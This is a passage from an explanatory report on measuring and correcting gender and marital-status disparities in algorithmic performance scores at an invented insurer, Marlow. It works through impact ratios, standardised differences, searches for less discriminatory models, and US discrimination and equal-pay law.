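| 3.50 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 3.76 | 60 | 44 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 4.00 | 32 | 21 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 4.50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.1 |

Lowering the cut-off from 3.76 to 3.50 reverses both results. The ratio rises to 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but z rises just above 1.96, which makes the difference statistically significant. As the cut-off goes up, the ratio falls steadily, but z also falls, because so few people get a bonus that chance could plausibly explain the difference. An employer therefore can't judge the score in general by testing it at only one cut-off, because the result applies only to that bonus scheme.

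The standardised difference avoids this problem by comparing average scores:

d = (men's average − women's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, pooled across men and women. At Marlow, d = 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25, so the average woman scores a quarter of a standard deviation below the average man. The value of d does not depend on the cut-off. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the analyst divides d by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), here 0.1, and gets 2.5.

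The difference in average scores is clearly significant, although the difference in bonus rates at Marlow's actual cut-off was not significant in the z-test. The results differ because comparing averages uses every handler's exact score, while the z-test uses only which side of the cut-off each score is on. Scores of 3.75 and 2.10 therefore count the same in the z-test.

The standardised difference (d) does not measure how much pay workers lose, and US law sets no threshold for it. If workers get a fixed bonus for reaching a cut-off score, their loss depends on where the cut-off is set. An employer should use d to judge the score and the impact ratio to judge the bonus scheme. If it plans to change the cut-off, it can use d to forecast the new impact ratio.

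### Small gaps and large ratios

When few people get the favourable outcome, a small difference between two groups' rates can be a large ratio. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested seven tools that automatically build models for users with little expertise. Each tool learned to predict promotions from a dataset of 54,808 employees, of whom only 8.5% had been promoted. The shares of men and women it would promote differed by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the tool.

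Narayanan's scale rates any gap of up to 10 percentage points as fair. That might be reasonable if half the staff were promoted, but it makes no sense when only 8.5% are. A model that promoted 8.5% of the men and none of the women would have a gap of 8.5 points and count as fair. Even the 2.7-point gap, which came from a tool called Dataiku and favoured women, could be serious. If Dataiku promoted 8.5% of the women, it promoted 5.8% of the men, a ratio of 0.68.

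Narayanan also used other measures, including the true positive rate, which is the share of promoted employees whom the model also picked. The tool RapidMiner's overall promotion rates for women and men differed by only 0.5 points, but it picked about 29% of the promoted women and 13% of the promoted men. Narayanan therefore rated it highly biased.

The impact ratio can understate a disparity when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. In the EEOC's example, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The ratio of the shares who remain eligible is 90/96, or 0.94, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet the hiring rule excludes Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often, and the EEOC would treat it as having a disparate impact. The same problem arises with scores that lead to discipline,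 because most workers are never disciplined, so an employer should compare the shares of each group who are disciplined as well as the shares who are not.

### New York City's scoring-rate method

A score may have no cut-off, for example when managers read it before deciding on a promotion. For such scores, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, uses the median, the score that divides the sample in half. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

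At Marlow the median score is about 3.44. Roughly 110 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women score above it, so the ratio is 90/110, or 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the bonus based on the same scores. The city's method is consistent because the cut-off is always the median, so an employer can't choose one that improves the result. But ratios are closer to 1 in the middle of the range, so the method is a poor guide to disparities in a reward that only the top few receive. For bell-shaped scores like Marlow's, the ratio at the median falls below 0.8 only when d exceeds about 0.28.

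The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion in the city. Under the city's rules, a score meets this test only if it is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. The law does not cover a performance score used only for bonuses or discipline, or one that managers consider alongside other criteria of equal weight.

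An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before using it and must publish a summary of the results. Narayanan notes that penalties start at $500. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a worker's lawyer could cite that figure in a Title VII case.

### Married women as a group

The auditor in New York must also report results for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Black women. The audit does not cover marital status, so it would not reveal the disparity for married women at Marlow. They received the bonus at 0.41 times the rate of married men, with a z of 3.3, while single women did slightly better than single men. The overall ratio of 0.73 combines these two results.

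A regression that includes both attributes shows the pattern directly. Fitted to Marlow's bonuses, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, it gives:

chance of a bonus = 0.26 + 0.08 × (married) + 0.04 × (woman) − 0.24 × (married woman)

The last term means that marriage is associated with a change in women's chances that is 24 percentage points worse than the change in men's. Its z is about 2.8, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

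The EEOC does not require employers to run such comparisons, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no disparate impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. A small change to Marlow's figures shows how this reasoning can fail. If 20 single men and 34 single women had received the bonus, the ratios for women and for married staff would both have been 0.89, but married women would still have received 14 bonuses and married men 34.

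Courts were slow to accept claims by groups defined by more than one trait. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal trial court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in a challenge to layoffs based on seniority. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly.

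Title VII covers both attributes in those cases, but it does not cover marital status. *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020) is therefore closer to Marlow's situation. A federal appeals court allowed several women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino to bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII based on sex and age together, although Title VII does not cover age. Married women could argue that the same reasoning applies to them. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII allows such combined disparate-impact claims, so the argument may not succeed everywhere.

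The more comparisons an analyst makes between subgroups, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by luck. Marlow's four groups allow six pairwise comparisons. A simple correction multiplies each probability by the number of comparisons. For married women and married men, this raises the probability from about 0.001 to about 0.006, which is still well below 5%. It is better to choose the comparisons before seeing the results, and an employer has good reason to include this one, given the evidence that managers may judge married women and married men differently.

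### Regression with controls

An employer will often reply that the women and men in these comparisons do different jobs or have different experience. Regression can take such differences into account. To allow for seniority, Marlow would fit:

score = a + b × (woman) + c × (senior) + error

The weight b is the average gap between women and men at the same level. Suppose that senior handlers average 3.75 and junior handlers 3.25, whatever their gender, and that 100 of the men and 50 of the women are senior. Then b is −0.125 without the seniority term and zero with it, so seniority seems to explain the whole gap.

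If Marlow promotes fairly, the lower average for women reflects a real difference in seniority. But if as many women as men had earned senior posts and managers passed over 50 of the women, controlling for seniority hides the discrimination. Statisticians call such a control a tainted variable. Past ratings, current salary and the difficulty of assigned work can be tainted in the same way, because managers decide them.

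Leaving out a legitimate control causes the opposite mistake. If Marlow had recently hired many women, they would have less experience than the men. A test that ignored experience could then attribute the resulting gap to the score, even though the gap will close as the women gain experience. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about race and pay, the Supreme Court held that a regression can be valid evidence even if it omits some factors that affect pay. The other side can still argue that the missing factors matter.

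Analysts should report b with and without each disputed control, and then test the control itself. For example, Marlow could check whether women and men with similar records had equal chances of promotion to senior handler. It should not control for every feature in the model, because b would then always be zero.

### Why these tests cannot detect a biased label

All of these tests measure differences between groups, so they can miss a biased label that produces no such difference. If women's work at Marlow deserves an average rating of 3.7 and men's deserves 3.5, but managers rate every woman 0.2 too low, both groups average 3.5. A model trained on those ratings can give men and women equal average scores. The impact ratio would then be about 1, and d and z would be about zero, even though every woman is underpaid for her work.

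Tests of accuracy don't help either, because they compare the model with the biased label, as happened with the retail chain's ratings of potential. Suppose 100 men and 100 women deserve promotion, and biased managers promote 80 of the men and 50 of the women. A model trained on these decisions picks 40 of the 80 men and 25 of the 50 women. Its true positive rate is 50% for both groups, so it looks fair, but it has picked 40% of the deserving men and 25% of the deserving women. Narayanan's results have the same limitation, because their true positive rates count only people who were promoted.

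*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a well-known example from medicine, an algorithm that predicted patients' health spending from their past costs. It was biased against Black patients because they had spent less on health care than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the problem in 2019 by comparing the scores with patients' actual illnesses. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers could not have found this by checking the predictions against spending.

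An employer needs a similar outside measure. Marlow could remove the names from a sample of closed claims and ask experienced handlers from another office to grade them. If, among workers with the same performance score, women's files get better grades than men's, the score underrates women, whatever the impact ratio is.

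## What can justify a disparity, and how may an employer correct it?

In US law, an employer can defend a score that disadvantages women by proving business necessity. A correlation between the score and managers' ratings may not be enough, because the ratings can contain the same bias. Even if the employer proves necessity, a worker can win by pointing to a model that serves the business as well with a smaller disparity, and research suggests that such models are common. As of December 2026, employers have considerable freedom to improve a model before they use it, but very little freedom to change people's scores by sex afterwards.

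### What business necessity requires

Title VII requires a practice with a disparate impact to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define that phrase, and some courts have read it strictly. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 60% of men and 12% of women passed. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully. The court accepted the run in 2002, after the authority showed that applicants who failed it were much less likely to be able to perform the job's physical tasks. An employer may therefore have to justify its cut-off as well as its score.

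The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do better work. The Supreme Court rejected one in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The employer, a North Carolina paper mill, had reserved its more skilled and better-paid lines of work for white employees until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer if they passed two general ability tests, but few did. Four months before the trial, the mill hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for the mill's officials to carry out. The study covered 105 employees, four of them Black, and compared their test scores with rankings by two supervisors.

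The supervisors did not know the test scores, and the scores correlated significantly with their rankings in some groups of jobs. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Court, still found four faults in the study. Other groups of jobs showed no such correlation. The study mostly covered jobs near the top, although the mill also used the tests for people starting lower down. Nearly everyone studied was white and experienced, while many applicants were neither. The mill had only asked the supervisors which employees "did a better job", so nobody could tell what standard each supervisor had applied or whether it had much to do with the work.

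The Court did not forbid validation against ratings, but it expected employers to collect the ratings with far more care. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 also warn that supervisors' ratings may be biased.

A model trained on ratings is also harder to validate against those ratings. The mill's tests came from outside the mill, so a correlation with the supervisors' rankings was at least some evidence that they measured ability. At Marlow, the invented insurer, the software set the weights to match the managers' ratings, so a correlation with those ratings shows mainly that the fitting worked.

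Validation can even favour the biased score. Suppose that men's and women's work at Marlow is equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that managers rate every woman 0.2 too low. A score that measured the work perfectly would have a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings. A score that copied the ratings, including their bias, would have a correlation of 1.00 and look more valid. Checking men and women separately would not help, because both scores would correlate perfectly with the ratings within each sex. The accurate score would also predict ratings 0.2 higher than the women received, so it would seem to overrate them.

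### Is a correlation a defence?

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst expected employers to be able to defend predictive models easily on grounds of business necessity. Courts and the Guidelines accept a practice that predicts future performance, and data mining is designed to find features that predict it. They concluded that, unless a worker has a practical way to show that the model's correlations are spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless" the model even if those correlations reflect past prejudice.

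Kim objects that this would make the defence a tautology, because every model uses features that correlate with its label and so every model would pass. She mentions a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the preinstalled one. Nobody knows why, and the link could be a coincidence. Kim would make the employer prove that no flaw in the data or the model biases the results, and that the model measures something that matters for the job. A correlation alone would not justify using the scores if nobody can tell what drives them.

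Barocas and Selbst predict how courts would apply existing law, while Kim proposes how courts should apply it. *Albemarle* gives Kim some support, since the Court did not accept the mill's tests despite significant correlations. But the Court objected to how the mill ran its study, and it might well have accepted a careful one. Barocas and Selbst are therefore probably right about a model with a well-measured label. Kim's objection is strongest when the label is a vague rating.

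Statistical significance is a poor safeguard when an employer has a lot of data. With 10,000 records, a feature that has a correlation of 0.02 with performance is significant, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation. If an analyst tries 1,000 useless features, about 50 will look significant by chance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, recommends that courts replace significance tests with a more flexible test of reasonableness. It also recommends judging a score's validity by whether it is based on the essential functions of the job. At Marlow, settling claims correctly would be an essential function, but working in the evening probably would not.

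### Equally accurate models with smaller disparities

A worker can still successfully challenge a valid score by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but this is hard to prove. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), a woman showed that a fire department's physical test had a disparate impact on female applicants. Judge William Conley ruled for the city because the test was job-related and she had not proved her case for a different test.

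Alternatives should be easier to find for a model, because many models can be about equally accurate, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose that 60 of Marlow's 200 men and 60 of its 200 women deserve a bonus. Model A wrongly selects 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women. Model B wrongly selects 10 men and 10 women, and wrongly rejects 10 of each. Both models select 120 workers and make 40 mistakes among the 400, so both are 90% accurate. But model A selects 80 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.5, while model B selects 60 of each.

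A more accurate model leaves less room for this kind of choice, because a perfect one has to reproduce any real difference between the groups. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where the conflict begins. In the simplest version of their measure, a model's utility is the share of deserving people it selects minus the share of undeserving people it selects. Suppose that 60 men and 44 women at Marlow deserve the bonus. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and pays 16 more men than women. The cheapest way to close the gap is to pay 16 more women, out of 296 undeserving people in total:

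utility with no disparity = 1 − 16/296 = 0.95

Therefore, for any model with a utility below 0.95, there is in principle an alternative that is at least as useful and has no disparity. Real models usually have a utility well below that. For example, a model that selects 70% of the deserving and 10% of the undeserving has a utility of 0.60.

But an employer may be unable to build the rival model from the data it has. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A firm with full information about the population could still efficiently find a model very close to it.

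They then tried a simple search, in which they retrained models on random samples of the data, chose the one with the smallest disparity out of 100, and tested it on new data. On US census records, where the models predicted who earned more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for a logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest, which combines many trees. The random forest also became slightly more useful, but the logistic regression became slightly less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

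In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of models on samples of 3,000 people from public data on income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. A firm that starts with an average model would gain less, because these figures compare the extremes.

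Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop such searches, which critics say could go on forever. After training each model, the firm calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from training another. This limit is the chance of beating the best model so far multiplied by the likely size of the improvement. The firm stops when the limit falls below a threshold that depends on the cost of training a model and the value of reducing the disparity. It can then show a court that further searching was unlikely to help.

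In these experiments, about 60 models were enough, because each one after that reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The computing for some four million models cost about $165. Hays and colleagues expect smaller gains and higher costs with the larger datasets common in industry. None of their models scored workers' performance.

Retraining would not change Marlow's formula, because fitting a weighted sum to the same data always gives the same weights. Marlow would have to vary the features, the label or the kind of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, suggests comparing different kinds of model as a first step that takes few resources.

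A small disparity in testing can also be luck. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule that memorizes people can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no disparity on another. They therefore require an alternative to be reasonably likely to do well on new people. In their search on the census data, the chosen model had the smallest disparity on new data only 30% to 73% of the time. An employer that tested and rejected a model that later proves fairer may therefore have acted in good faith. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test that regulators with limited data can use to check whether any less discriminatory alternative exists.

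### Who must search, and how much accuracy to give up

Workers rarely have the data or the money to search for a better model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that an employer should have to show that it made a reasonable search for one as part of proving business necessity. The paper finds some support in existing law. Under the Guidelines, an employer that validates a test should look for alternatives. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a case about a strength test that sharply reduced the hiring of women at a food plant, a federal appeals court treated proving the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

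*Albemarle* required the worker to show a less discriminatory alternative. In 1991 Congress wrote this step into Title VII by referring to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Black and colleagues point out that the law on alternatives was also unclear on that date.

It is also unclear how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues describe the case of Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model after concerns about discrimination. The model approved fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's features and found several less discriminatory models whose performance lay within the original's margin of uncertainty. Upstart replied that switching would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The process took most of two years, during which Upstart changed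 its model, and ended in an impasse.

Some courts require an alternative to be equally effective. SHRM, an association for HR professionals, reports that an EEOC official used the looser phrase "comparably effective" in a dispute over strength tests. It says that about 94% of men and 47% of women passed one of the tests.

The looser standard makes more sense for a score trained on biased ratings, because requiring an alternative score to predict those ratings equally well would rule out one that measured the work better. Black and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in defining alternatives by accuracy.

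### Correcting a score before and after the results are known

An employer can also be sued for how it responds to a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case, New Haven had given promotion exams in its fire department. According to Kim, 25 of 43 white candidates passed the lieutenant's exam, compared with six of 19 Black and three of 15 Hispanic candidates. All ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

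The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rate for Black candidates was 0.54 times the white rate, but this did not meet that standard, because the exams were job-related and the city lacked strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to adopt.

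Congress added a further limit in 1991, in section 703(l) of Title VII. When employers select people for jobs or promotions, they may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Even a change that treats everyone alike can break this rule if the employer makes it after seeing the results. One proposal in New Haven was banding, which rounds scores so that small differences disappear. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in the *Ricci* majority opinion that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have violated section 703(l). He also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

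Barocas and Selbst worried that *Ricci* would make it hard to correct a model already in use. Kim replies that the firefighters in that case had spent time and money preparing for an exam under announced rules, while nobody is entitled to have an employer keep using a particular model. Her reading makes more sense for future decisions, because otherwise an employer that learned of a disparity would have to keep using the model that produced it.

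Her argument is weaker for this year's performance scores, because employees may have worked towards a known target. If Marlow announces a bonus formula in January and changes it in December after seeing who would be paid, the handlers who lose out are in much the same position as New Haven's firefighters. It would be much safer for Marlow to change next year's formula instead.

### A better label or different features

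Marlow's best correction is to stop training the model on the managers' ratings. It could train the model on blind grades from another office instead of using them only to check the scores. If those grades are fair, the 0.2 penalty is no longer in the label, so no proxy can carry it into the scores. The new scores will match the managers' ratings less closely but measure the work better, and they will still reflect any real difference in the work. Because the same type of label is used for everyone, this is also one of the safest corrections under section 703(l) and *Ricci*, provided Marlow makes it before scoring anyone.

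Grading files to create a new label costs money, but an employer can sometimes create one from data it already has. Black and colleagues cite research on models for choosing which US tax returns to audit. Disparities were smaller when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a return was fraudulent.

*Hiring by Algorithm* proposes repairing the training data instead, and argues that the law should require it. A simple version at Marlow would add 0.2 to every woman's past rating before fitting the model. It is hard to know how much to add, and Barocas and Selbst warn that there is often no obvious way to remove past discrimination from data. The repair is easier to defend under *Ricci* because it comes before any new decision, but it adjusts ratings according to sex. If Marlow also used the repaired ratings directly to choose whom to promote, it would probably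 violate section 703(l).

Dropping a feature is simpler, and usually lawful if the employer does it before using the model, but it makes the model less accurate. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating a feature with caution, or as if it were protected, if its correlation with a protected attribute is above about 0.5. In the earlier example in which Marlow's only feature was long leave, the correlation between leave and gender was 0.22. Leave would pass this check even though it reproduced a little of the gender penalty, and several such features together could reproduce much more.

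Morse and colleagues also suggest replacing a troublesome feature with a direct measure of whatever makes it useful. If evening hours matter only because urgent claims arrive late in the day, Marlow could instead record how quickly each handler deals with them. That would credit a woman who handles urgent claims well without working many evenings.

### Using sex in training but not in scoring

An employer can also build a fairness constraint into the training. The software then minimizes a combination of error and disparity, for example:

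mean squared error + k × (men's average score − women's average score)²

The employer chooses k. A k of zero gives the disparity no weight, and a higher k allows more error in order to reduce the disparity. The table shows the results for the example with long leave. The last column gives the increase in mean squared error compared with deleting gender.

| Model | Penalty for leave | Gap between men's and women's averages | Added error |
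|---|---|---|---|
| Gender deleted | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Constraint with k = 5.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Gender and leave deleted | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

Halving the gap reduces accuracy only a quarter as much as closing it. But the constraint can hurt some of the people it should help. Compared with deleting gender, it lowers the scores of the 120 women who took no long leave by about 0.08 points and raises those of the 40 men who did by about 0.19 points. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova criticized such methods for this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). A model that scores people without using their gender can help women only through features that are common among women. Pope and Sydnor's method trains the model with gender and then scores everyone using the workforce average for gender. This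 only stops the model from using leave as a stand-in for gender.

The legality of these methods is disputed. Their defenders can point out that a man and a woman with identical records always get the same score, and that *Ricci* allows an employer to consider fairness while designing a test. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* urges courts to accept some fairness techniques as lawful ways to reduce a disparate impact.

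Opponents can reply that the employer chose the weights because of their effect on men and women. New Haven also treated all its candidates alike when it discarded everyone's results, but the Court still found disparate treatment because of the city's reason for discarding them. Even Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. They consider it safer to compare finished models and choose the one with the smallest disparity, because no decision about an individual would depend on that person's race. The same reasoning would apply to sex.

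As of December 2026, the Supreme Court has not decided whether an employer may train a model in this way. Pope and Sydnor's method should be easier to defend than a constraint, because it removes an effect of sex from the scores, whereas a constraint aims at a particular result for each sex.

### Separate cut-offs and adjusted scores

The most direct correction is to give women a lower cut-off or add points to their scores. In the earlier example, men at Marlow average 3.5 and women 3.375. A cut-off of 3.76 for men and 3.635 for women would give 60 bonuses to each group, instead of 60 to men and 44 to women. If the scores underrate women by exactly 0.125, the separate cut-offs make the decisions more accurate. If the scores are right, some women get a bonus while men who did slightly better work do not.

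Section 703(l) forbids this for hiring and promotion in either case. Congress was reacting to public employment offices that had scored candidates on the General Aptitude Test Battery only against others of their own racial group. A National Academies committee had recommended keeping a role for score adjustments, but the 1991 law banned them. Teaching notes from Portland State University give a narrower reading, under which employers could consider group membership if doing so made a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. The statute contains no such exception, so an employer who relied on that reading would take a considerable risk.

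Courts have been more flexible about physical fitness. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a male trainee challenged an FBI test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. A federal appeals court held that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes. No comparable physical difference between men and women affects how they handle insurance claims, so the case would not help Marlow.

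Section 703(l) does not appear to cover bonuses, because a bonus is neither a job nor a promotion. Separate cut-offs for men's and women's bonuses would still violate Title VII's general ban on sex discrimination in pay.

Section 703(l) does not mention marital status, so it does not stop a private employer from lowering the cut-off for all married staff, although many states' laws do. At Marlow, this would not address the problem, because married men already get the most bonuses and married women the fewest. Lowering the cut-off for married women alone would be sex discrimination under Title VII. Marlow would need a neutral correction, such as using a better label or removing the model's column for health plans that cover a spouse.

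## What changes when the score sets pay and bonuses?

When a score sets pay, equal-pay law applies alongside general discrimination law and puts a heavier burden on the employer. In the United States, if a woman earns less than a man for equal work, her employer has to prove that something other than sex explains the difference, and she does not have to prove intent to discriminate. That can be hard for an employer that does not know how its vendor's model works, and in the European Union the model's opacity can itself shift the burden of proof to the employer.

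### Equal work and unequal pay

The US Equal Pay Act forbids an employer to pay women and men in the same establishment at different rates for equal work. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Equal Pay Act of 1963* (1963) defines work as equal if the jobs require equal skill, effort and responsibility and have similar working conditions. The Act is part of the federal minimum-wage law, but it also covers managers and professionals, who are exempt from the minimum wage.

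In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out how an equal pay claim works. The worker first shows that her employer pays a man more for substantially equal work. The employer must then prove one of four defences: a seniority system, a merit system, a system that measures earnings by quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex". The worker does not have to prove intent. She also does not have to show at the outset that she works as well as the man, because the first step compares the jobs rather than the people in them.

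Suppose Marlow, the invented insurer, pays its claims handlers a yearly bonus of $1,000 for each point of their score, and its formula subtracts 0.2 points from every woman's score. A man who scores 3.5 gets $3,500, and a woman with an identical record gets $3,300. The EEOC's regulations count bonuses as wages, so she has shown unequal pay. Marlow could argue that it pays everyone the same $1,000 a point, but that argument fails if the number of points depends on sex.

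A woman could complete the first step just as easily if the formula ignored gender, because she would need only a man in the same job with a bigger bonus. The outcome of a claim over a score-based bonus therefore depends almost entirely on the defences.

If Marlow has no defence, it owes each woman the shortfall plus the same amount again, although a court can waive the doubling for an employer that acted in good faith. Claims normally go back two years, or three if the violation was wilful. A shortfall of $200 a year for two years comes to $800 per woman after doubling, or $160,000 if all 200 women give the written consent that the Act requires for joining a group claim. Marlow must also pay their lawyers. It cannot close the gap by cutting the men's pay, because the Act forbids an employer to reduce anyone's wage rate in order to comply.

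### Is an opaque score a merit system?

A bonus per claim closed would fall under the third defence, since it ties pay to the quantity of production. Marlow's score probably would not, because it estimates the rating a manager would give rather than measuring output.

The merit defence looks like a better fit, but courts do not accept every evaluation as a merit system. In *EEOC v. Aetna Insurance Co.* (1980), a federal appeals court described a merit system as an organized procedure that evaluates employees systematically against predetermined criteria. It added that employees must know about the system if it is not in writing. In *Ryduchowski v. Port Authority* (2000), another appeals court let a jury reject the defence because the employer had not shown that it applied its ratings systematically.

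A model does well on part of this test because it applies the same formula to everyone, which few managers do. The criteria are the harder part. Marlow's handlers may know that a score exists without knowing that it rewards evening hours, and Marlow itself may not know this if it bought the model. An unexamined decision tree has criteria only in the sense that its software follows some rule. The leading cases concern human evaluators, so any prediction about models is partly a guess, but an employer that can list the features and explain their weights is in a much stronger position.

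Knowing the criteria may still not be enough for the merit-system defence. If the managers whose ratings trained the model marked women down, the score reproduces their bias, and a system that rewards men for their sex is not a merit system. Marlow has to prove the defence, so it would need evidence that those ratings measured performance fairly, such as blind grading of claims files by another office.

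### Any other factor other than sex

The fourth defence is the broadest, and the federal courts disagree about how broad.

The Fresno County Office of Education hired Aileen Rizo, a mathematics teacher, as a consultant in 2009. The county set starting salaries by adding 5% to a new employee's previous pay, so Rizo started on $62,133. In 2012 she learned that a newly hired man was starting on $79,088. The other mathematics consultants were all men, and all earned more than she did, although she had more education and experience. The county conceded that the work was equal, and its only defence was that previous pay is a factor other than sex.

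The Ninth Circuit rejected the employer's defence. All eleven judges agreed that Rizo should win at this stage, but they gave different reasons. The majority held that only job-related factors count and that previous pay is not one, because it can carry earlier discrimination into the new job. Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two others, thought that previous pay alone was no defence but that an employer could consider it with other factors. Judge Consuelo Callahan also objected to ruling out previous pay entirely.

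Other courts read the words more literally. In *Wernsing v. Department of Human Services* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the employer's reason must be something other than sex but does not have to be a good one. The federal appeals court in New York similarly held in *Eisenhauer v. Culinary Institute of America* (2023) that the factor need not be related to the job. Some states, including California and New York, require a job-related factor under their own equal-pay laws.

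Under the literal reading, Marlow would have a good argument that a formula that ignores gender is a factor other than sex, even if it rewards evening hours for no good reason. Under the reading in *Rizo*, Marlow would have to show that the score is job-related, and any feature that records past pay would put its defense at risk. The literal reading fits the word "any" better, but it would let an employer defend almost any proxy for sex that it did not choose on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with an Act meant to stop employers from paying women less for equal work.

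Under either reading, a formula with a gender term fails, because the factor is then sex.

The employer must also prove that its reason does explain the difference in pay, not merely that it could. This is simple if software multiplies the score by $1,000, but harder if managers see the score and then choose the bonus, because Marlow would have to show that the score, and not the manager's preference, produced the gap. Without records of how a bonus was set, an employer could have a lawful reason for it and be unable to prove it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) recommends that regulators be able to inspect a "decision trail" of the data used, the rules applied, and any changes and who approved them. According to the memo, monitoring data often affect pay through ordinary payroll settings, such as a threshold for bonus eligibility, rather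 than through one identifiable pay algorithm.

### Household status and the J.C. Penney cases

The Equal Pay Act does not cover marital status, but a pay rule tied to a worker's household can still be challenged in court because of its effect on women. The retailer J.C. Penney let employees add a spouse to their medical insurance only if they were the "head of household", meaning they earned more than the spouse. The rule applied equally to men and women, but it excluded far more women than men because husbands usually earned more than their wives.

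The company won in two federal appeals courts. In *Wambheim v. J.C. Penney Co.* (1983), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the rule had a disproportionate effect on women but found that the company had an adequate business reason, which was to cover the employees with the greatest need while keeping the plan's cost down. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *EEOC v. J.C. Penney Co.* (1988), although it also wrote that the fourth defence "does not include literally any other factor".

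These rulings would be little help to an employer that gave married men or main earners a higher performance score. J.C. Penney was defending an insurance plan, where a family's need is at least relevant. A score is supposed to reward work, and a worker does not handle claims better because a spouse earns less. In its equal-pay regulations, the EEOC says that head-of-household status has no relationship to job performance and that it will closely scrutinize any employer that relies on it.

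*Wambheim* is also a weaker precedent than it was. It relied on a 1982 decision, *Kouba v. Allstate*, that let employers use a factor reasonably for an acceptable business purpose. *Rizo* overruled *Kouba* and required the factor to be job-related. It would be hard to describe a spouse's earnings that way.

### How Title VII's pay rules differ

The Equal Pay Act does not help a woman whose job no man does, but the Supreme Court held in *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981) that Title VII can. An Oregon county paid the female guards in its jail less than the male guards. The jobs were not equal, since each man supervised more than ten times as many prisoners and the women also did clerical work. But the women alleged that the county's own survey had valued their jobs at about 95% of the men's, while the county paid them about 70% as much.

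The Court ruled by five votes to four that the plaintiffs could sue under Title VII without showing equal work. Marlow's customer-service staff, who are mostly women, could rely on the same rule if Marlow deliberately gave them a less generous bonus formula than its claims handlers because of their sex.

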